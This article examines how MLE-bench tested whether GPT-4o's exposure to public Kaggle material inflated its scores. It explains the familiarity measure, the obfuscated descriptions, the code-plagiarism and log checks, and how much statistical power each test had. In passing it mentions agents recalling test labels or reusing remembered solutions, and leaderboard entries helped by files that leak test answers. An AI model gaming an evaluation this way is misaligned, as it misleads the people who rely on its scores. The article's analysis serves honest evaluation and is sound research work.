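# The MLE-bench contamination check: GPT-4o's familiarity with Kaggle competitions and its scores

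## What MLE-bench measures and how public Kaggle material could inflate its scores

MLE-bench is a benchmark of 75 tasks in machine learning engineering, which involves preparing data, training models on it and running experiments to improve them. OpenAI released it on October 10, 2024, to measure how well AI agents can do this work on their own. An agent here is a language model that a program, called a scaffold, runs in a loop so that it can write, run and revise code. All 75 tasks are past competitions from the website Kaggle, so agents' results can be compared with those of the people who competed. But the data, the discussions and many of the winning solutions are public, and language models may have been trained on them. In *MLE-bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) checked whether this exposure had raised the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI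 model of that year, and found no evidence that it had. How much this finding tells us depends on what goes into a score and how public material could raise it.

### Kaggle competitions and medals

In a Kaggle competition, the host publishes a training set of examples with their correct answers, called labels, and a test set without labels. Competitors train models to predict the missing labels and upload their predictions, which Kaggle scores by a metric the host chose in advance. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses the "private" score, which Kaggle calculates on a reserved part, according to a Kaggle handbook published by Packt. Chan and colleagues compare agents with the private leaderboard because they found that some competitors had tuned their submissions too closely to the public one.

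Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals to the top of the ranking. The cut-offs depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams + 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams + 0.2% |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold place for every 500 teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 win gold, the rest of the top 100 win silver, and the rest of the top 200 win bronze. Some Kaggle competitions award no medals, but Chan and colleagues apply the cut-offs to all 75. Their main measure is the medal rate, the share of an agent's attempts that would have earned at least bronze. A perfect score is very hard to achieve, as only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

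### From competition to offline task

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions. They dropped the community-run ones, which Kaggle vets less strictly for quality, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. One criterion, which bears directly on contamination, was to avoid datasets used heavily outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the 75 competitions they kept by difficulty. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

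Each task consists of a description copied from the competition's website, the data, a grading program and a snapshot of the private leaderboard. The agent has 24 hours on a machine with a single GPU to produce a file of predictions for the test set. It can use a local checker any number of times to confirm that the file's format is valid, but the checker gives no score. The grading program then scores the file using the competition's own metric and finds where it would have placed among the human entries.

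Kaggle often keeps test labels secret even after a competition ends, so in most cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and left the agent the rest to train on. They kept the original test set for four competitions whose test labels had since been released. They checked that the example submissions scored similarly on the original and new test sets. The comparison with humans remains approximate, because the test examples usually differ and the agents often have newer tools than the competitors had.

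### The 2024 scores

Agents' results vary a lot from one run to the next, so Chan and colleagues ran each agent through the competitions several times, with each independent repeat called a seed. Agents usually got three seeds, but GPT-4o with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle-style tasks, got 36, for a total of 2,700 attempts. It won medals in 8.7% of them (standard error 0.5 percentage points), or six to seven medals per pass through the benchmark. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 16.9% with the same scaffold over 16 seeds. This was the best result in the paper, and Chan and colleagues included it in their announcement.

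The standard error estimates how much the average over seeds would vary if someone repeated the experiment. It equals the spread of the individual seeds' scores divided by the square root of the number of seeds. For GPT-4o, a standard error of 0.5 points over 36 seeds implies that single runs differed by about 3 points, or roughly two medals. With that spread, three seeds would have given a standard error of about 1.7, close to the 1.8 that the paper reports for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was run with three seeds. Two standard errors on either side of GPT-4o's mean give a rough 95% range of 7.7% to 9.7%. That range reflects only chance variation between runs on these 75 competitions. It doesn't measure how GPT-4o would do on other competitions, which is where contamination would show.

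Much of GPT-4o's difficulty was in producing a valid submission, which only 54.9% of its attempts with AIDE did. About two thirds of its medals came from the 22 easiest competitions. The scaffold also affected its medal rate, which was 4.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold.

Newer agents have since surpassed these scores. On the leaderboard in the *MLE-bench* code repository, a February 2026 entry that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a medal rate of 61.3%, in half the running time. A few entries score higher, some of them with help from task files that give away test answers. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) call the benchmark the standard testbed for such agents and note that published results rarely rest on more than three seeds. GPT-4o's result rests on 36, so its low score is unusually well measured.

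### What counts as contamination

Researchers use the word "contamination" in two senses. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, use it to mean overlap between training data and test data. They hold that this overlap matters even if no score rises, because a test is supposed to be unseen. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as artificially inflated performance that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. They reason that training sets are now so large that some overlap is almost certain, so finding it reveals little about whether a score is reliable.

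Chan and colleagues adopt a definition of contamination based on its effect. Under this definition, Kaggle material in a model's training data contaminates MLE-bench only if it raises the model's score without raising its ability on new tasks.

Dekoninck and colleagues measure inflation as a model's actual score on a benchmark minus its expected score. They estimate the expected score from the model's result on a second, comparable benchmark, using other models' results to relate scores on the two. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on this reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the inflation is 35 percentage points.

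Comparing a model's benchmark scores with its scores on reference problems can detect different kinds of memorisation, depending on the reference problems chosen. Reworded benchmark problems show whether a model has memorised the wording. New problems of the same kind also show whether it has memorised how to solve the benchmark problems, which rewording can miss. Memorised methods are the greater concern for MLE-bench, because most of what circulates about an old Kaggle competition is advice on how to win it.

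### Four routes to an inflated score

Public material about a benchmark can reach a model in many forms. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, as well as plain copies of benchmark files. *AgentGA* (2026), which presents an agent tested on another set of Kaggle competitions, warns that the underlying models may have seen task descriptions, data preparation recipes or complete solution code, but it does not measure the effect. Public material can raise an MLE-bench score in four distinct ways, and the benchmark's defences work much better against some than against others.

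An agent could recall the test labels. MLE-bench's new splits make old submission files useless because the test examples have changed, but the new examples come from Kaggle's public training data, whose labels anyone could download. The new test labels are therefore more exposed than Kaggle's secret ones. MLE-bench's rules require predictions to come from a model separate from the agent and forbid the agent to fill in answers from its own knowledge. Chan and colleagues use a program to check the agents' logs for breaches. The size of a test set can also be an obstacle. The competition on detecting cancer in tissue images has a new test set of about 45,000 images, and an agent that wrote out that many labels from memory would be hard to miss.

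Published code is more practical to remember. Kaggle hosts notebooks, which combine code with commentary, and many contain successful solutions. Splitting the data differently offers no protection, because a good training program works almost as well on nine tenths of the data. The rules forbid agents to look up solutions online, and Chan and colleagues compare the submitted code with the top 50 notebooks for each competition and disqualify close matches. Remembered code that an agent has substantially rewritten can still pass this check.

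An agent could also reuse a winner's strategy, which Chan and colleagues concede is difficult to detect. Suppose a winning team explained in a forum post that one type of network, trained on images at two resolutions, beat everything else. An agent whose model had been trained on the post could follow that plan but write all its own code. It would break no rule, its code would not resemble any notebook, and the new split would not remove its advantage. The logs might not reveal the reuse either, because an agent that knew the field well could choose the same plan on its merits. Engineers also improve by reading winners' write-ups, and a lesson that helps on the next competition too is real ability. The strategy counts as contamination only if it helps on the old competition alone, and inspecting a single attempt cannot establish that. In slides for the 2025 ICLR conference, Chan and colleagues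 wrote that they had not been able to show effects of contamination but that it was "still a worry".

The remaining route is through the pretrained models that agents use, rather than the language model's memory. Like human competitors, agents often build on publicly released image or text models, which may have been trained on examples that now serve as test data. One of the 75 tasks is to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. According to the textbook chapter *Dog Breed Identification (ImageNet Dogs) on Kaggle*, the task's data is a subset of ImageNet, the image collection on which many public models were trained. The problem was known well before MLE-bench. *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* (2017) describes removing all 120 dog breeds from ImageNet before training a model for an experiment on dog photographs, because off-the-shelf models would already have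 been trained on the test images. Kaggle competitors exploited the overlap. In the forum thread *Dog Breed Identification challenge*, one participant recalled a notebook that reached an error of about 0.07 by using an ImageNet model unchanged, and said this trick was almost never useful elsewhere.

Neither the splits nor the rules prevent this shortcut, because a new test set drawn from the same photographs is still part of ImageNet, and the predictions come from a separate model, as the rules require. An agent could benefit even if its language model had never read about the competition. Human entrants had the same shortcut, so the medal cut-offs already partly reflect it, but a medal won this way is weak evidence of skill on new images.

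### Signs of memory, and why they do not settle the matter

Chan and colleagues report two observations that suggest models had absorbed material of this kind. In early experiments, they gave GPT-4's base model (trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions) the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition, where entrants predict who survived the shipwreck, and the model correctly produced several more rows. They also tried to evaluate Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because the service kept blocking its outputs as "recitation", or repetition of existing text.

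Neither observation bears directly on the question. The first involved GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and the Titanic competition, which is not among the 75 tasks. Titanic is such a popular exercise that it is close to a worst case for contamination. In the Gemini case, the paper does not identify the text that set off the filter, which could have been winning solutions or stock code that appears in thousands of programs.

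Clear proof that a model remembers Kaggle material would not by itself show that its medal rate is inflated. Remembered material raises the rate only if the agent uses it while writing its solution and wins a medal it would otherwise have missed. Knowing the best approach does not raise the rate when an attempt ends without a valid file, as 45% of GPT-4o's did, or when the competition is easy enough for the agent to win a medal without that knowledge.

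A model that cannot reproduce a dataset verbatim may still know something about it. Silvestri and colleagues asked six openly available models to reproduce rows of a Titanic dataset, and none reproduced more than 12 out of 250. In an easier test, the models saw a row with some values missing and had to choose the right ones from five options. Every model did better than chance, and accuracy dropped substantially when codes replaced the names and categories in the table, which suggests prior knowledge of that dataset. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much such knowledge adds to a score on an ordinary task, and they note that it may add nothing if the task never prompts the model to use it.

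Evidence of inflation has to come from the scores themselves. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for it in two ways. They checked whether an agent using the model does better on the competitions whose web pages the model predicts best, and they hid which competition each task came from to see whether the medal rate fell.

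## The familiarity test: how it was measured, what it found and what it could miss

If public material about a competition helps GPT-4o, the model should do best on the competitions it is most familiar with. Chan and colleagues therefore measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition's web pages and compared it with the agent's performance.

### From token probabilities to a familiarity score

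A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Chan and colleagues define a model's familiarity with a document as the mean probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the document, and *p* is the probability of token *t<sub>i</sub>* given all the text before it. The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 would mean that the model predicts every token with complete certainty.

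For each competition, the researchers took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically winners' accounts of their approach. *Familiarity experiment*, the guide to the released code, explains that they found the posts through Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about the site, and kept a list of the links. For the main page, they used the same description that the agent receives as its instructions. A competition's familiarity is the simple average over its documents, so a short post counts as much as a long one.

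The probabilities come from GPT-4o's base model. Because each token requires a separate request to the model, the code samples up to 1,000 random positions per document by default. Sampling adds little error. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the standard error from 1,000 samples is at most 0.016 for one document and 0.007 for the average of six. The code also requests only the ten most likely tokens at each position. If the real token is not among them, the code counts its probability as zero.

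### The performance measure and the result

Performance in this test means normalised score, not medals. The scale runs from the sample submission, an example file that shows the required format, to the score needed for gold:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{sample submission's score}}{\text{gold-medal score} - \text{sample submission's score}}$$

Suppose the sample submission is 50% accurate, bronze requires 88% and gold requires 90%. An agent with 80% accuracy gets a normalised score of 0.75 and no medal. The normalised score can distinguish between attempts that win no medal, which is useful for an agent that wins nothing in more than nine attempts out of ten. But it can also make an important gain look small. A remembered trick that raised the agent's accuracy from 86% to 88% would win it a medal but raise its normalised score by only 0.05.

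The code averages an agent's normalised scores over its runs and gives every failed submission a 0, the same score as a valid submission that only matches the sample. Scores have no lower limit, so a submission much worse than the sample can get a large negative score. One competition with such a score could distort a correlation in either direction.

Chan and colleagues plotted familiarity against normalised score and reported "no correlation". The chart's caption makes the narrower claim of "no positive relationship", which would also be true if the relationship were negative. Neither the text nor the caption gives a coefficient. The released code calculates Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It prints the coefficient and a p-value above the chart. But the list of runs that supplied the performance scores is blank in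 the released version, so the coefficient can't be calculated from the code alone.

The missing coefficient matters because "no correlation" can describe different results. With 75 competitions, any coefficient between about −0.23 and 0.23 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A coefficient of 0.02 would suggest that familiarity has little to do with performance, while 0.2 would hint at a relationship worth investigating. The release includes the saved familiarity scores, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with runs of their choice, but they would need access to GPT-4o's base model to recalculate the scores.

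### Why an average can hide memory

Take a passage of four tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01. The first three might be ordinary words, and the last a detail that nobody could guess, such as the name of the network that won. The arithmetic mean, which the familiarity score uses, is 0.55. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is 0.24. Now suppose that the model has partly or fully learned the last detail from its training data:

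| Probability of the last token | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Ordinary words dominate the familiarity score, and a model can predict those without having seen the page. A tenfold rise in the probability of the most informative token barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it nearly doubles the geometric mean.

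Many tests for training data instead average the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to using the geometric mean. A few misspellings or user names can lower that mean sharply. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to them and would still detect a page the model had memorized. But it is weak at detecting partial knowledge, which is more likely if the model saw a winner's post only once or twice in training. The saved scores can't be converted to geometric means, because the ten-token cut-off introduces zeros and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

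Averaging over documents dilutes the signal again. If memory raised a model's familiarity with one winning post from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other five documents stayed at 0.5, the competition's score would rise only to 0.53. Both kinds of averaging make well-remembered competitions look more like the rest, which weakens any correlation that exists.

### Whether predictable text is remembered text

Chan and colleagues cite earlier work on memorisation for the idea that models give higher probabilities to text from their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the start of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40% of the passages in a sample chosen to favour repeated text. Larger models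 memorised more, and passages that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to be memorised.

This supports the premise, but the experiment used a comparison model, which the familiarity test lacks. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of them. Most of those were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The comparison let them distinguish what a model had memorized from what it could predict, which the familiarity test cannot do.

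*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes memorisation as an "unusually high probability" for a particular training sequence. Whether a probability is unusually high depends on what a model would give the text without having seen it, which varies with how predictable the writing is. The page for one MLE-bench competition, on magnetic interactions between atoms, contains a list of deadlines, a table of prizes and a sample file whose rows are nearly identical. Any capable model can easily predict much of that. Long documents also tend to score higher because they repeat their own vocabulary.

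Such differences in style mostly add noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. They could also create a false positive if harder competitions have more technical pages, because unusual vocabulary would lower the familiarity scores of the competitions on which agents do badly. Subtracting the familiarity score of a model that had never seen Kaggle would remove much of the problem, but a capable one would be hard to find.

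The design does favour detection in one respect, because each probability takes all the preceding text into account. Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts. The largest model they tested completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

### How well probability tests detect training data

Later research has measured how often tests based on token probabilities succeed when researchers know, or have good reason to believe, which items a model has seen. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried several detectors on mathematics problems. One used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value suggests that the model has memorized the text. On the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, it flagged 87.6% of the contaminated problems and 1.1% of the clean ones. The 87.6%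 overstates the detector's general accuracy on contaminated problems, because the contaminated set contained only problems the model could complete word for word.

When He and colleagues reworded the problems, the share of contaminated problems that the detector flagged fell to 29.2%. On a newer model, Qwen-3-8B, it flagged 70% of contaminated problems in their original wording, but also 40% of clean ones. Sensitivity to wording matters particularly for MLE-bench because a model could learn a winning method from other people's summaries without assigning an especially high probability to the winner's own post. The familiarity test would then miss that exposure.

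Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They measured how often a detector ranked a question from the training half above one from the other half, where guessing would score 50%. Three simple probability-based detectors averaged about 73%. One averaged over all tokens, and the other two, which used only the least likely or the most likely tokens, did no better. Focusing on rare tokens therefore might not have improved the familiarity test. A detector that compared the model with a reference model reached 89%, which fits the case for using a baseline.

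A brief period of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for correct answers to other questions, cut the three simple detectors' performance to about 58%. The contaminated model still scored about 7 percentage points higher than one with clean training. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models that were already strong at reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so seen and unseen questions looked alike.

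These failures do not directly undermine the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model of this kind and Chan and colleagues measured its base model, before reinforcement learning could hide the signal. Their method would be much less reliable on the finished version of a reasoning model such as o1-preview. Seen and unseen text could also be hard to tell apart with GPT-4o, because a model that has read thousands of Kaggle posts may predict a new one nearly as well as one it has read. That would reduce the differences in familiarity that the correlation depends on.

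### From a familiar page to a better score

The test measures familiarity in GPT-4o's base model, but the agent runs on the finished model, so even a perfect measure of what the base model had read would not show what the agent used. If later training made the model less likely to draw on posts it remembered, familiarity could be high without inflating scores, and a finding of no correlation would be correct. But that training could also include Kaggle solutions, which would raise the agent's scores without changing the base model, and the test would miss them.

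Popular posts also may not contain useful knowledge, since a post can become popular because it welcomes beginners, reports a fault in the data or disputes a rule. The familiarity score leaves out Kaggle's notebooks. If GPT-4o had learned a solution from a notebook or from a winner's code elsewhere on the web, its familiarity score might still be low, which would also tend to hide any effect of contamination on its competition results.

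About 45% of GPT-4o's attempts failed to produce a valid submission, which reduces any measured effect of familiarity. Suppose that remembering a strategy raises the normalised score of a valid submission from 0.6 to 0.7. If failures count as zero, the average over all attempts rises only from 0.33 to 0.38, about half as much. The effect would shrink less if remembered code also helped the agent to produce valid files. Failure rates may also differ between competitions for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a dataset that overloads the machine, which adds noise.

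Difficulty could bias the result the other way, producing a positive correlation between familiarity and score even if the agent never used anything it remembered. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 19.0% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions, 3.2% at medium and 5.6% at high. Old, easy competitions often serve as exercises, so people have discussed and copied their material for years, and models memorize repeated text more readily. GPT-4o should therefore be more familiar with these competitions, and it should also score higher on them because they are easy.

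Chan and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, so a positive correlation between familiarity and score would have been hard to interpret. Its absence is less reassuring than it first looks, even though the test seems to have favoured finding one. If familiarity tracked how much a model had read about a competition, and the most discussed competitions were also the easiest, some positive correlation should have appeared. Either the more discussed competitions among these 75 were not generally easier, or the familiarity score is a poor measure of exposure, or something offset the pattern.

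The scoring scale may have offset any benefit from familiarity. A smaller share of teams wins gold in larger contests, so popular ones tend to set a stricter standard for a normalised score of 1, which could lower agents' scores on the most familiar competitions. Testing the familiarity measure itself would help to choose between these explanations. OpenAI could have compared GPT-4o's familiarity with posts known to be in its training data and its familiarity with similar posts written after the data was collected, but the paper reports no such comparison.

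### How large an effect the test could miss

The paper gives no estimate of the smallest effect the test could detect, but the number of competitions is enough for a rough calculation. After a standard transformation, a correlation based on *n* points has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.118 for 75 competitions. To detect an effect four times out of five at the 5% significance level, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is 0.33 on the transformed scale, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. The test would miss anything weaker more than one time in five:

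| True correlation | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.32 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 5% |

This estimate is slightly generous because the code leaves out any competition that lacks a score for the sample submission. Running the agent more often would not help much, because extra seeds make each competition's average more precise but the test would still have only 75 data points.

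Even if the true correlation were 0.32, which is not a small effect, the test would have a one in five chance of finding no significant result. If normalised scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across competitions, a figure chosen only for illustration, that correlation would put the most familiar quarter of competitions about 0.24 ahead of the least familiar quarter, on a scale where 1 is gold.

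The calculation also concerns the correlation between performance and the familiarity score, not between performance and what the model has read. If the familiarity score has a correlation of 0.5 with real exposure, and is otherwise unrelated to performance, the measured correlation is half the true one. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and the test would miss it about 60% of the time. Exposure would need a correlation of 0.64 with performance for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

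Adjusting for difficulty by testing each level separately would give the test even less power. The smallest correlation it could detect four times out of five would be 0.57 among the 22 low-complexity competitions, 0.44 among the 38 of medium complexity and 0.67 among the 15 of high complexity. A single regression on both difficulty and familiarity would lose much less power, and it could be run on the saved scores.

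A correlation between familiarity and scores can reveal contamination only if some competitions are more contaminated than others. If GPT-4o had learned equally useful material about all 75, every score could be too high and the correlation would still be zero. Adding more competitions of the same kind would not solve this. Detecting uniform contamination requires either a comparison with competitions the model could not have read about or a way to make the same competitions harder to recognise. MLE-bench used obfuscated descriptions for the second purpose.

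## Disguised descriptions and copied code: the other checks

For their second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to hide where each task came from. They removed the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text that was not strictly required. They also added an option to hide references to Kaggle in the AIDE scaffold.

GPT-4o with AIDE then attempted the obfuscated versions with 10 seeds, for a total of 750 attempts. Its medal rate was 8.4% (standard error 1.0 percentage points), compared with 8.5% (standard error 0.6) with the original descriptions. The paper does not explain why the 8.5% differs slightly from the 8.7% in the main results.

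### Why rewriting tests cause more directly

Rewriting the descriptions lets researchers compare each competition with itself. Because the data, metric, medal cut-offs and agent stay the same, a difference in the medal rate cannot be due to the competitions' difficulty, whereas a correlation with familiarity could be. The test also doesn't require measuring what the model has read.

The rewritten-description check assumes that memory would help only if the agent recognised the competition from its description, recalled a solution and used it. If rewriting prevents recognition and the medal rate holds steady, the agent was probably not relying on recalled solutions. But the rate would also hold steady if the agent still recognised the competitions after the rewriting.

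Rewriting a description can also change the score for reasons unrelated to memory. A shorter description might help the agent focus, or might leave out something useful. If the shorter text helped about as much as the loss of recognition hurt, the two effects would cancel out.

### How large a loss the result allows

The paper gives no margin of error for the difference, but the two standard errors are enough to calculate one. For independent sets of runs, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

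$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.2$$

The observed loss was 0.1 points, with a rough 95% range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 2.2. A loss of 2.4 points would be over a quarter of GPT-4o's score, or nearly two medals per pass through the benchmark.

If a quarter of GPT-4o's medals had depended on recognising the competition, and the new descriptions had made recognition impossible, the experiment would still have found no significant difference more than half the time. The true loss had to be about 3.3 points, nearly two fifths of the score, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

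Extra seeds would have helped here, unlike in the familiarity test, because the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. With 36 seeds for each version, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.7, and the same result would have ruled out losses above roughly 1.5 points.

The medal rate is also a coarse measure. If an agent dropped from gold to bronze without its remembered solution, the rate would not change. GPT-4o with AIDE won no medals in 11 of the paper's 19 task categories, so the rate could not fall there. The test still works as a check on GPT-4o's own medal rate, because competitions without medals cannot have inflated it, but less can be inferred from the result about stronger agents, which win medals in some of those categories. Normalised scores would have shown smaller changes, but Chan and colleagues report only medals for this experiment.

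### What the new descriptions still reveal

Chan and colleagues print one arbitrarily chosen description before and after rewriting. It belongs to champs-scalar-coupling, the competition on magnetic interactions between atoms:

| Part of the description | Original | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and prizes | A group from four British universities; five prizes of $2,000 to $12,500 | Removed |
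| Scientific background | Several paragraphs on magnetic resonance | Removed |
| Task | Predict `scalar_coupling_constant` for pairs of atoms | Almost the same wording |
| Metric | Explanation and formula | One sentence |
| Data | Ten files, with their names and contents | The same ten files |
| Sample submission | Rows starting with number 2324604 | The same rows |

A model that knew this competition could probably still recognise it. The target column has an unusual name that contains most of the competition's name, and few other projects would combine it with files such as `mulliken_charges.csv` and `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv`. Programs written for the competition have to use these file and column names, so the names should appear throughout the public notebooks. The rewriting removed details specific to the web page but kept the ones most closely tied to solution code.

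It also removed a warning that five of the files cover only the training molecules. An agent could discover this by inspecting the data, but might first waste time on a model that needs the missing information.

This competition was poorly suited to detecting remembered solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues found that MLE-bench's preparation script left out the three-dimensional structures that Kaggle had provided for the test molecules. A winning method that relied on those structures would have failed even if the agent remembered it perfectly.

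One example cannot show how well the other 74 descriptions hide their origins. Chan and colleagues could have asked GPT-4o to name the competition behind each new description, then compared medal rates on the ones it failed to name, but they report no such check. The check matters because models can recognise a disguised task. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a study of AI agents in biology, Zhang and Li (2026) replaced the gene names in ten tasks with codes. Models still answered one task correctly 80% of the time without seeing its data, because they recognised the study from its background text.

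### A later comparison of prompts

*ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Kaggle tasks in several languages, compared MLE-bench's obfuscated descriptions with its own structured summaries on ten competitions, running the model DeepSeek-Reasoner with AIDE three times per version. The structured summaries gave better results on five of the ten. All 30 runs with the summaries succeeded, while with the obfuscated descriptions, one of the three runs failed on each of five competitions.

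Trofimova and colleagues conclude that clear descriptions help a model understand the task without enabling shortcuts based on memory. The experiment cannot support the claim about shortcuts, because neither version it compared was the original, recognisable Kaggle description. It therefore does not measure how much recognition helps.

Even the evidence on clarity is limited. Better results on five of ten competitions are no more than chance would produce, and the difference between five failures in 30 runs and none in another 30 falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. Failures also weigh heavily in the scores because Trofimova and colleagues gave a failed run an error of 100 where lower is better. Two runs with errors of 0.5 and one failure would therefore average 33.7.

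If the wording of a description affects how often an agent produces a valid file, rewriting the MLE-bench descriptions could change the medal rate for reasons unrelated to memory. Chan and colleagues do not report the rate of valid submissions for the obfuscated versions, which would have helped to separate this effect from that of memory.

### Checking for copied code and handwritten answers

An agent that copied a public solution should leave evidence in its code. Chan and colleagues looked for this evidence with Dolos. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as a way to find and explore suspicious similarities in students' programs.

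Dolos first converts each program into tokens that do not depend on the names of variables and functions, so renaming them does not hide copying. It then fingerprints sequences of 23 tokens and scores each pair of files by the share of fingerprints they have in common. Chan and colleagues compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 notebooks for its competition and planned to review any match above 60%. No winning submission by GPT-4o or o1-preview with AIDE had a match above that threshold.

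This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against an agent having remembered and adapted code, because changing one token alters every 23-token sequence that contains it. A structural change every 23 tokens would remove all the shared fingerprints, even if the program still worked in much the same way.

A separate check searched the agents' logs and code for rule violations. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered three questions about each medal-winning run: whether the agent had written its predictions without using a model (for example, by recalling test labels from memory), whether it had called another language model for help, and whether it had tried to access unauthorised data or code.

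The checker flagged 0.6% of GPT-4o's winning runs with AIDE for handwritten predictions, and 14.1% of o1-preview's. It also flagged 11.8% of the winning runs by Meta's Llama 3.1 for attempts to reach unauthorised resources. Human reviewers found that every flagged run was a false alarm. Chan and colleagues call the checker "overly cautious", which is safer in a screening tool than missing violations. But the false alarm count doesn't measure how many real violations the checker misses. Planting known violations in the logs would have tested that, but the paper reports no such test.

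### A stricter search with a stronger agent

Brilliantov and colleagues repeated the plagiarism check in 2026 on their own agent, Malena, which works through each task in a single long coding session and is much stronger than GPT-4o with AIDE. They compared Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions.

Dolos's default score divides the material two files share by all the distinct material in both, so a short file copied from a long one gets a low score. An agent's program with 300 fingerprints, all taken from a notebook with 3,000, would score 10%. A fully copied program would have to be at least 60% as long as the notebook to reach MLE-bench's threshold. Kaggle notebooks are often much longer than an agent's files, so the default score is likely to miss this kind of copying.

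Brilliantov and colleagues therefore measured containment, the share of the smaller file that also appears in the larger one. In the example above, containment would be 100%. To set thresholds, they compared public human solutions with one another. They flagged an agent's file only if both its containment and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile of those comparisons. The threshold for containment was 14.3%.

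None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions. Most pairs came from different competitions, where copying is unlikely, but the search also covered every pair from the same competition. At the 99th percentile, containment was 2.0% for pairs of agent and human solutions and 45.3% for pairs of human solutions. These results are stronger evidence against copied code than the original check, although they cover a different agent and only 30 competitions.

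A second comparison depended less on exact code. Brilliantov and colleagues used a language model to turn sections of each program into lists of numbers, so that similar code would get similar numbers. Within the same competition, Malena's typical solution was about as similar to a human solution as human solutions were to each other. Malena's closest matches to human solutions were less similar than the closest human pairs, so this comparison also found no sign of near copies. The typical similarity is harder to interpret, because it could come from remembered strategies or from ordinary good practice.

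Their logs contain an example of this ambiguity. In a competition on grading eye disease from photographs, Malena used pseudo-labelling (training a model partly on predictions for unlabelled images) with two different language models, in runs that shared no information. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, but they also describe pseudo-labelling as a technique borrowed from the Kaggle community. Both models could have learned it from the same public posts, and neither code comparison would reveal that.

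They also argue that a model that had memorised solutions should do nearly as well when it writes a program in a single reply as when it can explore the data and run code. In their experiments, the strongest models did much better with access to the data and tools. This is evidence against memory of complete, working programs. But an agent that remembered only a winning strategy would still need to adapt it to the files, fix errors and tune the result, so it could benefit from both memory and tools.

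### What Chan and colleagues concluded

Chan and colleagues concluded from the familiarity and obfuscation tests that GPT-4o's familiarity with the competitions "does not systematically inflate its scores". They acknowledged that subtler effects remained possible but called the effects of contamination on their results "minimal". The obfuscation test is too imprecise to support "minimal", because it cannot rule out a loss of a quarter of the medals. The evidence better supports a narrower claim they make with the results table, that an agent that naively repeated solutions to familiar problems should have done worse with the new descriptions, and GPT-4o did not do significantly worse.

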